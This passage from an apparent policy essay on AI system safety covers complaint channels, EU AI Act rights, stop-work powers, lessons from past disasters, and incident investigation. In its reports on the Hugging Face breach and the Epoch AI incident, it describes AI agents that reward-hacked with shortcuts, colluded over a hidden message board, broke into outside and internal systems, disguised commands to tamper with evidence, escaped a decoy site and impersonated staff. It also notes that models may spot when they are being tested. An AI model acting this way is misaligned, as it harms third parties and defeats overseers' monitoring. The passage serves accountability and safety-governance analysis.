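Several conditions made this possible. The errors were public, so anyone could check them. Volunteers could recognise a mistake quickly, and they grouped the mistakes before passing them on, a step that may be missing in De Gemeente. The developers read the page and could change the model. Volunteers also held real power. On the English edition, a committee called the Bot Approvals Group decides which automated programs may edit articles. It can shut down a program that goes against the community's wishes, and it doesn't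 need help from the people who run the scoring service to do so.

Halfaker led the development of ORES, so he is partly describing his own work. More importantly, the patrollers who corrected the Italian model were its users. The affected stakeholders were the editors whose work it flagged, and they were in a weaker position. At one recommended setting, the English model cut the patrollers' workload by 88 per cent and still caught three-quarters of the damaging edits. But nearly four in five of the edits it flagged were harmless, and the editors who made them faced a suspicious reviewer.

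Wikipedia's earlier quality control tools, built mostly by and for people who fought vandalism, sent newcomers automatic warnings, and research linked the tools to a long decline in the number of editors. Newcomers who left in annoyance filed no reports, and it was outside researchers who noticed that they had gone. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) still lists bias against new and unregistered users among the drawbacks of ORES. An organisation that wants to hear from affected people has to seek out those who have stopped using the system, as well as read its complaints page.

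### What the law gives affected people

The most important legal changes are in the European Union's AI Act, which gives affected people some rights. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed some of the duties it imposes.

| Provision | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Public bodies and some other users of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |
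| Article 77 | Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a supervisory authority | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | A person whom a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects can demand an explanation | 2 August 2026 |

Article 27 is the closest the Act comes to hazard analysis with affected people in mind, but it lets the organisation decide whether to consult them. It also requires the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, to produce a standard questionnaire and an automated tool to help fill it in. The July amendments let organisations refer in the questionnaire to their existing data protection assessments. This saves work, but officials who can complete a questionnaire at their desks have little reason to meet a claimant. In De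 Gemeente, for example, the city did not have the capacity to involve citizens and civil society, as the Dutch rights assessment is supposed to do. The Act mentions stakeholder participation in design only among the aims of voluntary codes of conduct.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act provides for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the article covers decisions in which a person has the final say, unlike the EU's data protection rule on fully automated decisions. Such explanations would help in the situation the SyRI court criticised, where people could not find out which facts counted against them.

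Its date of application is open to dispute. Under *Article 113* as amended, the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and the law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), explains that the delay is limited to Chapter III. But Chapter III contains the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and for benefits tools these apply only from December 2027. Before then, a city that wanted to refuse an explanation could argue that it had no high-risk system to explain. Even after that date, most older systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties unless their designs change significantly. Avola might never qualify as high-risk, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. For the purposes of feedback this is a bad exclusion, because a wrongful refusal harms a resident just as much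 when it comes from a rule engine as when it comes from a neural network.

Article 77 provides a form of protected access. The amended version requires the supervisory authority to hand over the documents in accessible language and, where necessary, to obtain them from the company or public body. The right of access belongs to national bodies that supervise or enforce duties under EU law on fundamental rights, which may exclude a municipal ombudsman like the one in the Dutch study.

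People can use Article 85 to complain about the largest AI companies. Since July the AI Office alone has supervised most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model, and it may investigate after a complaint. But the complainant must allege that someone broke the Act, and people can suffer losses even when everyone has followed the rules. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a company, the Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines, but the amendments set no such deadline for answering an individual.

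There is little evidence of a similar role inside the companies. Kallina and colleagues summarise a study by Groves and others, who found that AI practitioners knew the good practices for public participation but rarely reported any at their own workplace, mainly because participation takes time and money. Groves and others had chosen practitioners who already favoured the idea, so participation may be rarer still elsewhere. Developers of general-purpose models also cannot list the people their products will affect, and Kallina and colleagues leave open how participation should work when the uses are unknown. A developer could begin with the hospitals, employers and public offices that it knows buy access to its models, and ask each of them for a yearly count of complaints, sorted by type.

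## Giving safety staff the power to stop work

Hazard analyses and complaints prevent harm only when they change a decision, and launch dates are especially hard to change. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger flew in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching because the forecast was colder than the rockets' design allowed. NASA managers objected, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. The next day a rubber seal in one of the boosters failed, and all seven astronauts died. The engineers had been free to speak, but managers with a schedule to keep could overrule them within hours. The fourth recommendation is therefore that an organisation give its safety staff the power to stop work and settle in advance which warnings will be decisive.

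### Six lessons from past disasters

Kroll and colleagues draw six "unlearned lessons" from disasters and find a counterpart to each in AI companies. The Challenger disaster illustrates *poor risk perception*. Several teams at NASA and its contractors knew something about the seals, but nobody combined what they knew. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch, described a "normalization of deviance", in which people accept a fault as normal because it has not yet done visible harm. The AI counterpart is treating good benchmark scores as evidence of safety.

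Commercial pressure led Boeing to suppress much of the safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. According to Kroll and colleagues, AI companies have similar incentives, because staff targets reward releases and growth, while safety reviewers have no veto.

The 1986 Chernobyl accident illustrates a *permanent rush*. Soviet leaders wanted reactors built faster, and the nuclear industry ignored design flaws to keep up. Before the accident, the plant postponed a safety test for many hours so that it could keep supplying factories that had production quotas to meet. The test fell to a late shift that did not recognise the reactor's dangerous state. The counterparts in AI are talk of a "race", rapid product cycles and trial versions that customers come to depend on. Kroll and colleagues also cite the USS Scorpion, a submarine that the US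 Navy lost in 1968 after cutting safety work from its overhaul to get it back to sea. This example is weaker support because the cause of the sinking is still disputed.

Silicon Valley Bank illustrates a culture of *no bad news*. Its risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. In technology companies, managers sideline research on harms or pass the findings to lawyers and press officers, who treat them as a threat to the company's reputation.

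The lesson that *safe components do not imply safe systems* restates Leveson's point about reliability. Engineers at Chernobyl had made small, poorly documented changes to the control rods, and investigators found no single part that had failed. An AI company makes the same mistake if it relies only on filters and "guard models" that check another model's output to keep its systems safe.

The remaining lesson, *kick the can*, is about organisations that push hard decisions down to operators and then blame them. Many people blamed the pilots for the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, but the researcher Madeleine Elish traces it to how the crew and the automation interacted. She calls a person who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone". A nurse assigned to check a medical chatbot's advice is in the same position when she misses a dangerous recommendation.

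Kroll and colleagues chose these cases because they ended badly. Engineers also give warnings before launches that go well, but few people write about those, so the cases cannot show how often warnings are right. That rate matters because stopping work costs money. Suppose a two-week delay costs a company $50 million and a failed release would do $2 billion of damage. If the delay is long enough to find and fix the fault, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 2.5 per cent, or 1 in 40.

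The company's managers may count only the damage the company would pay for. If that is $200 million and other people would bear the rest, stopping work is worthwhile for the company only when the chance of failure is above 25 per cent. The managers would then overrule many stops that were worth making overall, even if no one was careless or dishonest.

### Arrangements an outsider can check

Each lesson suggests an arrangement that a regulator or auditor could verify without having to judge a company's attitudes.

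| Lesson | Arrangement | What an outsider could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Warning thresholds that managers accept before work begins | The thresholds and the date on which managers signed them |
| Incentives | Safety staff whose pay, budget and jobs do not depend on product targets | Their contracts, and the name of whoever can dismiss them |
| Permanent rush | A minimum period of testing that a launch date cannot shorten | The dates of the final version and of its release |
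| No bad news | A route to the board or a regulator that bypasses line managers | The concerns staff raised last year and the replies |
| Safe components do not imply safe systems | One named person who can halt a release even if every separate test has passed | The name, and the last occasion on which that person did so |
| Kick the can | A record of which manager accepted each remaining risk | The signatures |

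As with the benefits agency's reclaims, one person should be able to stop a release, and restarting it should take at least two. A chief executive may still need to overrule a stop, but should have to give the reasons in writing and tell the board. The people who see a problem first must also have the power to stop work. Macrae (2022) reports in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* that before the fatal Uber crash, the company's test staff had no power to halt testing over a safety concern.

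If a company has not delayed a release in five years, it may have had no reason to, or its staff may believe they would lose the argument. The company can use a drill to test their power to stop work. Kroll and colleagues describe "chaos engineering", in which operators deliberately cause faults in a live system to rehearse recovery. A safety team could order a halt on an ordinary day and time how long the work takes to stop. If hospitals or benefits offices already use a service, the drill should include switching to the previous version, because cutting off the service could itself cause harm.

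A safety team's independence depends partly on its resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, whose job was to prevent AI from disempowering or destroying humanity. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team received about 1 to 2 per cent. Outsiders therefore need to know how much of its promised resources a safety team received, as well as whether the team exists.

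Decisions also need traceable records, so that an investigator can follow a system's behaviour back to the requirement or decision behind it. Manufacturers make this possible by keeping a design history file. Kroll and colleagues distinguish traceability from transparency, which may mean only publishing information. Software tools save every change to the code automatically, but developers seldom record as carefully why they changed a goal or dropped a requirement. For a model release, the record should list any unresolved objections, who decided to go ahead anyway, and the evidence they relied on.

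### The error budget

The software industry already has a working method for stopping releases, which Kroll and colleagues cite as proof that these lessons apply to computing too. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, agree in advance with managers on an "error budget", the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. When the service has used up its budget, the company stops launching new features.

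Suppose a service handles 100 million requests every 30 days and its managers have agreed that 99.9 per cent must succeed. The budget is then 100,000 failed requests in any 30-day period. On day 6 a new feature causes 60,000 failures, which leaves 40,000 in the budget. On day 14 another feature causes 50,000, which brings the total to 110,000. Launches then stop, though engineers may still release fixes. If there are no more failures, the freeze lasts until day 36, when the day 6 failures drop out of the 30-day count and the total falls to 50,000.

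Managers accept the rule before they know whose launch it will delay, so nobody has to argue later about whether the next feature looks safe. Product teams also have a reason to be careful, because one team's mistake uses up everyone's error budget. The standard textbook says the budget "removes the politics" from these negotiations. Kroll and colleagues reply that it only moves the politics to the point where managers set the target and decide whether to override it. Managers usually can override a freeze, but the culture makes this deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

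Safety staff should copy this commitment in advance but not the budget itself, because the budget permits a planned amount of failure, whereas system safety aims to avoid the defined losses altogether. A failed request may make a user wait a second, and one failure is much like another. If the invented benefits agency allowed itself the same 0.1 per cent among its 100,000 households, it could wrongly take the rent money of 100 families and still meet its target.

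An error budget also acts too late to prevent severe losses, because it relies on small failures being frequent enough to warn of a big one. A plant that might explode once in thirty years would have its full budget until the day it exploded. Finally, an online company loses customers when its service goes down, so it has its own reason to keep to the budget. Where the harm falls on people who aren't customers, Kroll and colleagues expect that a binding commitment will have to come from outside, through regulation or pressure from stakeholders.

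### Leading indicators

For severe losses, the measure should be a *leading indicator*, one that shows risk rising before any loss occurs. A hazard analysis is a good source of leading indicators because it rests on assumptions that can stop being true.

The benefits agency's safeguard depends on its three caseworkers having time to check each flag, which is about 48 minutes per flag at the tool's higher error rate. The agency might agree that the head of payments must warn the director if the time falls below 40 minutes, and must stop taking new flags if it falls below 30. If one caseworker then resigns, the time falls to 32 minutes and the head of payments must warn the director. If the supplier next updates the tool and it produces 10 per cent more flags, the time falls to 29 minutes and the intake stops before any household has lost money.

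An AI developer could set thresholds for stopping work based on the number of days between a model's final version and its release, the number of serious findings past their deadline, or the number of exceptions managers have granted to the testing rules. All three are signs of haste and are easier to measure than a model's intentions. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* includes a warning from David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested and may behave differently in use. A threshold based only on test results might therefore never be reached.

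People can also distort these indicators. A caseworker can leave a file open over lunch to make the check look longer, and a developer can close a finding without fixing it. Someone with no stake in the release should take the measurements and inspect a sample of the underlying cases.

### Culture, critics and paperwork

Executives often respond to a disaster by promising a better safety culture. The sociologist Susan Silbey warns that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. Kroll and colleagues agree that culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. A culture of openness can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but this lasts only if the airline has decided to accept the resulting delays or lost fares. Some team training does help crews overcome hierarchy and develop a shared understanding of the situation,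 but it should not be expected to substitute for authority.

Appointing a critic has similar limits. In experiments on group decisions, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that a devil's advocate, someone assigned to disagree, has limited effect if the dissent is not authentic or the group treats it as a formality. The sociologist who helped Jatho and colleagues find hazards was a useful critic, but that panel wanted to find hazards. Critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. A "premortem" may work better than a devil's advocate because everyone takes part. The team imagines that the project has already failed and each member suggests why, which lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

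Documentation can become what Michael Power, who studies auditing, called "expensive but meaningless rituals". A company can satisfy every row of the table above with signatures given without thought. Kroll and colleagues warn that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none. An auditor should therefore look for a release that the company changed because someone objected. If the files contain hundreds of signatures but no delays, the signatures probably mean little.

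### Resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two resignations in 2026 give some evidence of how much weight warnings carry in leading AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, rather than fake. He said that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

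Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here" about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. This was his own view, not a company statement. His reply shows that a senior member of staff at Anthropic can voice an alarming opinion openly, which would have been unusual at Silicon Valley Bank, but it does not show that anyone at Anthropic can halt work because of such an opinion.

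David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later with a more detailed complaint about how the company works. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that the company thrives by trial and error, which it calls "iterative deployment", and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow in scale as systems become more capable. Early missile engineers had to abandon the same approach, known as fly-fix-fly.

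Robinson wants AI companies to copy the aviation and nuclear industries by planning slowly and building in layers of backup, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. Nuclear plants are careful partly because an outside body can close them, which his comparison leaves out. In 1987 the American nuclear regulator ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty.

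According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring and making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. The reply lists controls, while Robinson's complaint was about how hastily people apply them. But the company had also shelved a model that week after it failed safety tests, so it does not always put launches first.

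Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, had already made this complaint when he resigned in May 2024, saying that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). Leike, Coxon and Robinson all describe the rush and the incentives that Kroll and colleagues list. All three left their companies, however, and colleagues who thought the companies careful enough had no reason to publish an essay. None of the three public accounts centres on a release that safety staff tried to stop and managers pushed through. The accounts are good evidence that experienced safety staff believed their warnings carried too little weight, but much weaker evidence about which arrangement was missing. Resigning also removes someone from the company who might have used a power to stop work.

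### Protection for people who object

Staff will use a power to object only if it is safe to do so. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for offering few details. The agreements could explain the lack of detail, but so could the signatories having little to report, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

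A similar problem arose in October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like. But he objected that OpenAI had not said what kind of information was involved, and that without knowing this, nobody could judge whether such a drastic step was justified. An outside body that heard such cases in confidence could judge them without publishing the secrets. Kroll and colleagues point to aviation and medicine, which have protected channels for reporting hazards.

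General whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries safety staff is legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish or gag certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken the law. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. But the Act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices the same danger has to rely on the general laws.

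In the European Union, the directive that protects whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, but only when they report a breach, so it does not cover reports of dangerous decisions that comply with the Act. Neither law lets the person who reports a danger stop the work. An attorney general or a supervisory authority may take months to investigate, and the company can release the model in the meantime.

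## Reporting and investigating incidents

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew and the controller had misunderstood each other about how low it was safe to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way of warning other airlines. The fifth recommendation is that organisations report and investigate their incidents, including near misses like United's, under a just culture.

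### How aviation learns from failure

After the TWA crash the United States set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and controllers send NASA accounts of their mistakes, and NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. Pilots can be frank with NASA because it has no power over their careers. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

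An independent body investigates the accidents themselves. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) dates the first such investigation to 1912, and Britain created a permanent investigation body in 1915. The American body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), writes no safety rules, so it is free to criticise the agencies that do. It can demand documents and testimony. Airlines and manufacturers lend it experts, but the Board alone decides on the findings. The law keeps those findings out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide information from the Board.

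The Board addresses each recommendation to a named agency, company or association and publishes it. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to reply. The Board grades the replies and keeps a public record of them. It cannot force anyone to comply, but by its own count recipients have acted on more than 80% of its recommendations.

Macrae fears that AI governance is following the example of the Blade Runner, a film policeman who hunts down and destroys rogue androids, with a closed process that looks for a deviant part or person to punish. A "tin kicker", slang for an air crash investigator, instead starts from the idea that strange behaviour may have made sense to the person at the time, and tries to find out why.

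### Just culture

A reporting system fails if people expect punishment for using it. Suppose a caseworker at the invented benefits agency admits that she confirmed sixty fraud flags without opening the files because the queue had grown too long. If the agency dismisses her, her colleagues will keep quiet about their own shortcuts, but if it never disciplines anyone, a caseworker who confirms flags out of spite will also go unpunished. A just culture has to encourage reports like hers and still allow discipline for deliberate abuse.

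Dobbe takes the method for setting one up from Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot. The organisation first designs the process for handling mistakes and risky acts. The process must be separate from performance reviews, make clear how people will reach their judgments, and allow appeals. The caseworker would therefore report to someone who does not write her appraisal. The organisation then decides who takes part, so that the panel includes impartial members and people who know the job. A caseworker from another office could explain how a queue of 200 files affects careful work. Finally, the organisation decides who chooses the panel. If the director whose staffing decisions produced the queue appoints every member, staff will expect the panel to protect the director.

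A family that lost its home because of those sixty flags may see all this as officials excusing one another. Dobbe acknowledges that people sometimes see system safety as a way to shift responsibility from humans to "the system". The protection should apply only between employees and their employer, and should not shield the agency from a court or delay the family's compensation.

Looking for a single cause misleads investigators much as looking for a culprit does. Dobbe uses the psychologist John Carroll's term "root cause seduction" for the appeal of one cause that seems to explain a complex accident. Every accident has a long history, and the "root" is often where the investigator stopped looking further back. Investigators tend to stop at the person who acted last or at a replaceable part, since either lets the organisation declare the problem solved.

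### The crashes at Williston and Tempe

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the truck's white side against a bright sky. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, looked for a defect and closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding one.

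The NTSB also investigated, and examined why the driver had stopped watching the road. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes, with his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The Board blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for inattention. Although NHTSA found no defect in the car, the Board concluded that Tesla's design had contributed to the fatal crash because it "permitted the car driver's overreliance on the automation" and let him use Autopilot in ways that Tesla's own guidance ruled out. The Board added that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing its path.

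The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her movement history, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

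An investigator looking for a root cause could have stopped at any of these facts. Prosecutors decided against charging Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB looked beyond the operator to Uber's management and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test and include a plan for managing the risk of inattentive operators. The table shows what happened to four of the NTSB's other recommendations.

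| Inquiry | Recommendation | To whom | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | Keep automation from working where it was not designed to, and monitor drivers' attention better | Tesla and five other carmakers | Five replied. Tesla had not done so 881 days later. In 2023, under pressure from NHTSA, it recalled two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers |
| Williston | Make carmakers report crashes and mileage in a standard form | NHTSA | NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes in 2021, but not mileage |
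| Tempe | Finish building a safety management system | Uber | Uber promised one within five years, then sold the self-driving unit in 2020 |
| Tempe | Make companies submit safety assessments before testing | NHTSA | NHTSA left the assessments voluntary |

Macrae points out that Uber's timetable was five years, about as long as its partner expected it would take to put large numbers of self-driving cars on the road. The record is poor for a method that works well in aviation. Airlines and aircraft makers deal daily with a regulator that can ground their aircraft, so they have reason to take the NTSB's advice. Tesla strengthened its checks more than six years after the NTSB recommended it, and only once a regulator that could force a recall took up the matter.

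### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of AI agents could break into software. Agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps without supervision. Each was supposed to work alone, with no internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them discovered that they could leave one another notes on a server that supplied them all with software.

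METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had already used a shortcut to get the answer to their task. They believed an automated scorer would reject it and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for shortcuts, so the attack gained them nothing.

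The dates in the next table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. Security staff rebuild it, which erases the messages, and testing resumes |
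| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13–19 July | Agents turn to OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It notifies Hugging Face and then the public |

KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, and in its forensic analysis it counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

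OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike and identified several causes. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Training had rewarded some complicated forms of cheating. Agents also trusted one another too readily. One hesitated to attack a real company, then went ahead when another wrote "GO".

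The company had also run these tests without the monitors it used elsewhere to read its models' reasoning. It calculated afterwards that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The team that had seen trouble in May knew things that the leaders handling the July outage did not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The breach might not have happened if the tasks had allowed agents to give up, if the monitors had been running, or if the May warning had reached those leaders, so it would be arbitrary to call any one of these failures the root cause.

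### What outsiders could examine

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two people to OpenAI along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They were unpaid but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their report runs to 91 pages and OpenAI's technical account to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had published its own proposal for such investigations the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, so the proposal can be compared with what METR got.

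| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | OpenAI had locked away the main one, and METR could not query it |
| Read complete records of what the agents did | METR read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part of the activity |
| Interview staff | METR spoke in some depth with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for the origins of the behaviour | Out of scope |
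| Judge whether the company's remedies would work | Out of scope |
| Spend weeks or months on a full investigation | METR had six days on the premises |

The transcripts were so long that METR's team relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR caught it making errors and said it could not rule out that the model had misled the team. The agents had also tampered with the evidence by disguising some of their commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small experiments. METR could still trace the main events by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

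OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing, and it praised the company's openness. It also admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this worry affected some editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for investigators to have access like the NTSB's, required by law if necessary.

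Nobody outside OpenAI has answered some of the most useful questions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI as saying it is still an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". OpenAI says it is still reviewing why its detection and response fell short, and it has not explained publicly why the May warning went no further. METR had agreed not to examine the company's response. Nobody outside the company has tested its theory of how training produced the behaviour. METR also did not examine whether agents had used the message board to attack other targets, although OpenAI found that the agents had compromised credentials on four more platforms.

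OpenAI has changed its rules in response. For the most severe alerts, for example, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In aviation, an outside body would have recommended such changes and followed up on them, but OpenAI wrote the list of changes itself and reports on its own progress.

California's attorney general may learn more than METR did. He opened an investigation in September and then, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. He sued in November, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can uncover documents that METR was unable to ask for, but it also gives everyone at the company a reason to say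 as little as possible.

### The reports by Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

In an October 2026 incident, Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI models for safety, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for nonexistent answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The incident led to two reports. One of them, Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data.

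Trajectory published its own account on the same day in November. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) compares the two. Epoch AI, the target, described what the agents had done to it and proposed that evaluators should at minimum get consent before testing, monitor the tests and report fully afterwards. Trajectory explained what had gone wrong inside the company. It had redirected the agents to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the real one. Trajectory also disclosed that a manager's medical leave had left a gap in oversight, a kind of failure that METR's inquiry at OpenAI had excluded.

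A company was running agents on the open internet with nobody to take over when one person fell ill. An investigation that finds this is more useful than one that blames the absent manager.

In August, OpenAI named impossible tasks and agents that would not stop among the causes of the Hugging Face breach. Trajectory combined the two in October. An evaluator may have good reason to study how agents behave under that kind of pressure, but OpenAI's report was a strong reason to do so away from other people's websites. Publishing a lesson does not ensure that the right people act on it, so the NTSB would have addressed a recommendation to each evaluation company and asked for a reply.

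Neely thinks that voluntary reports like these will do more than legislation for now, as ship insurers' inspections did before governments regulated shipping. Neely attributes both organisations' discipline to the certainty that the other would publish. That is plausible for Epoch AI and Trajectory, and Hugging Face's announcement five days before OpenAI's may have had a similar effect. But this pressure works only if the victim notices the incident and can make it public. A family that loses its benefits because of a bad score lacks the server logs and readership that Epoch AI had, and may not know that software was involved.

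### Who must report what

Several laws now require developers to report incidents, whether or not the victim can publish.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
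| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

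The duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which may uncover incidents that a company has missed. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will have little effect before that Act's high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

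The deadlines usually start when a developer learns of an incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. A 72-hour deadline would not have sped up that discovery, though better monitoring could have.

### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later added that the law does not aim to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

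SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm that the breach did not cause. Two require a death or injury, caused either by a developer losing control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

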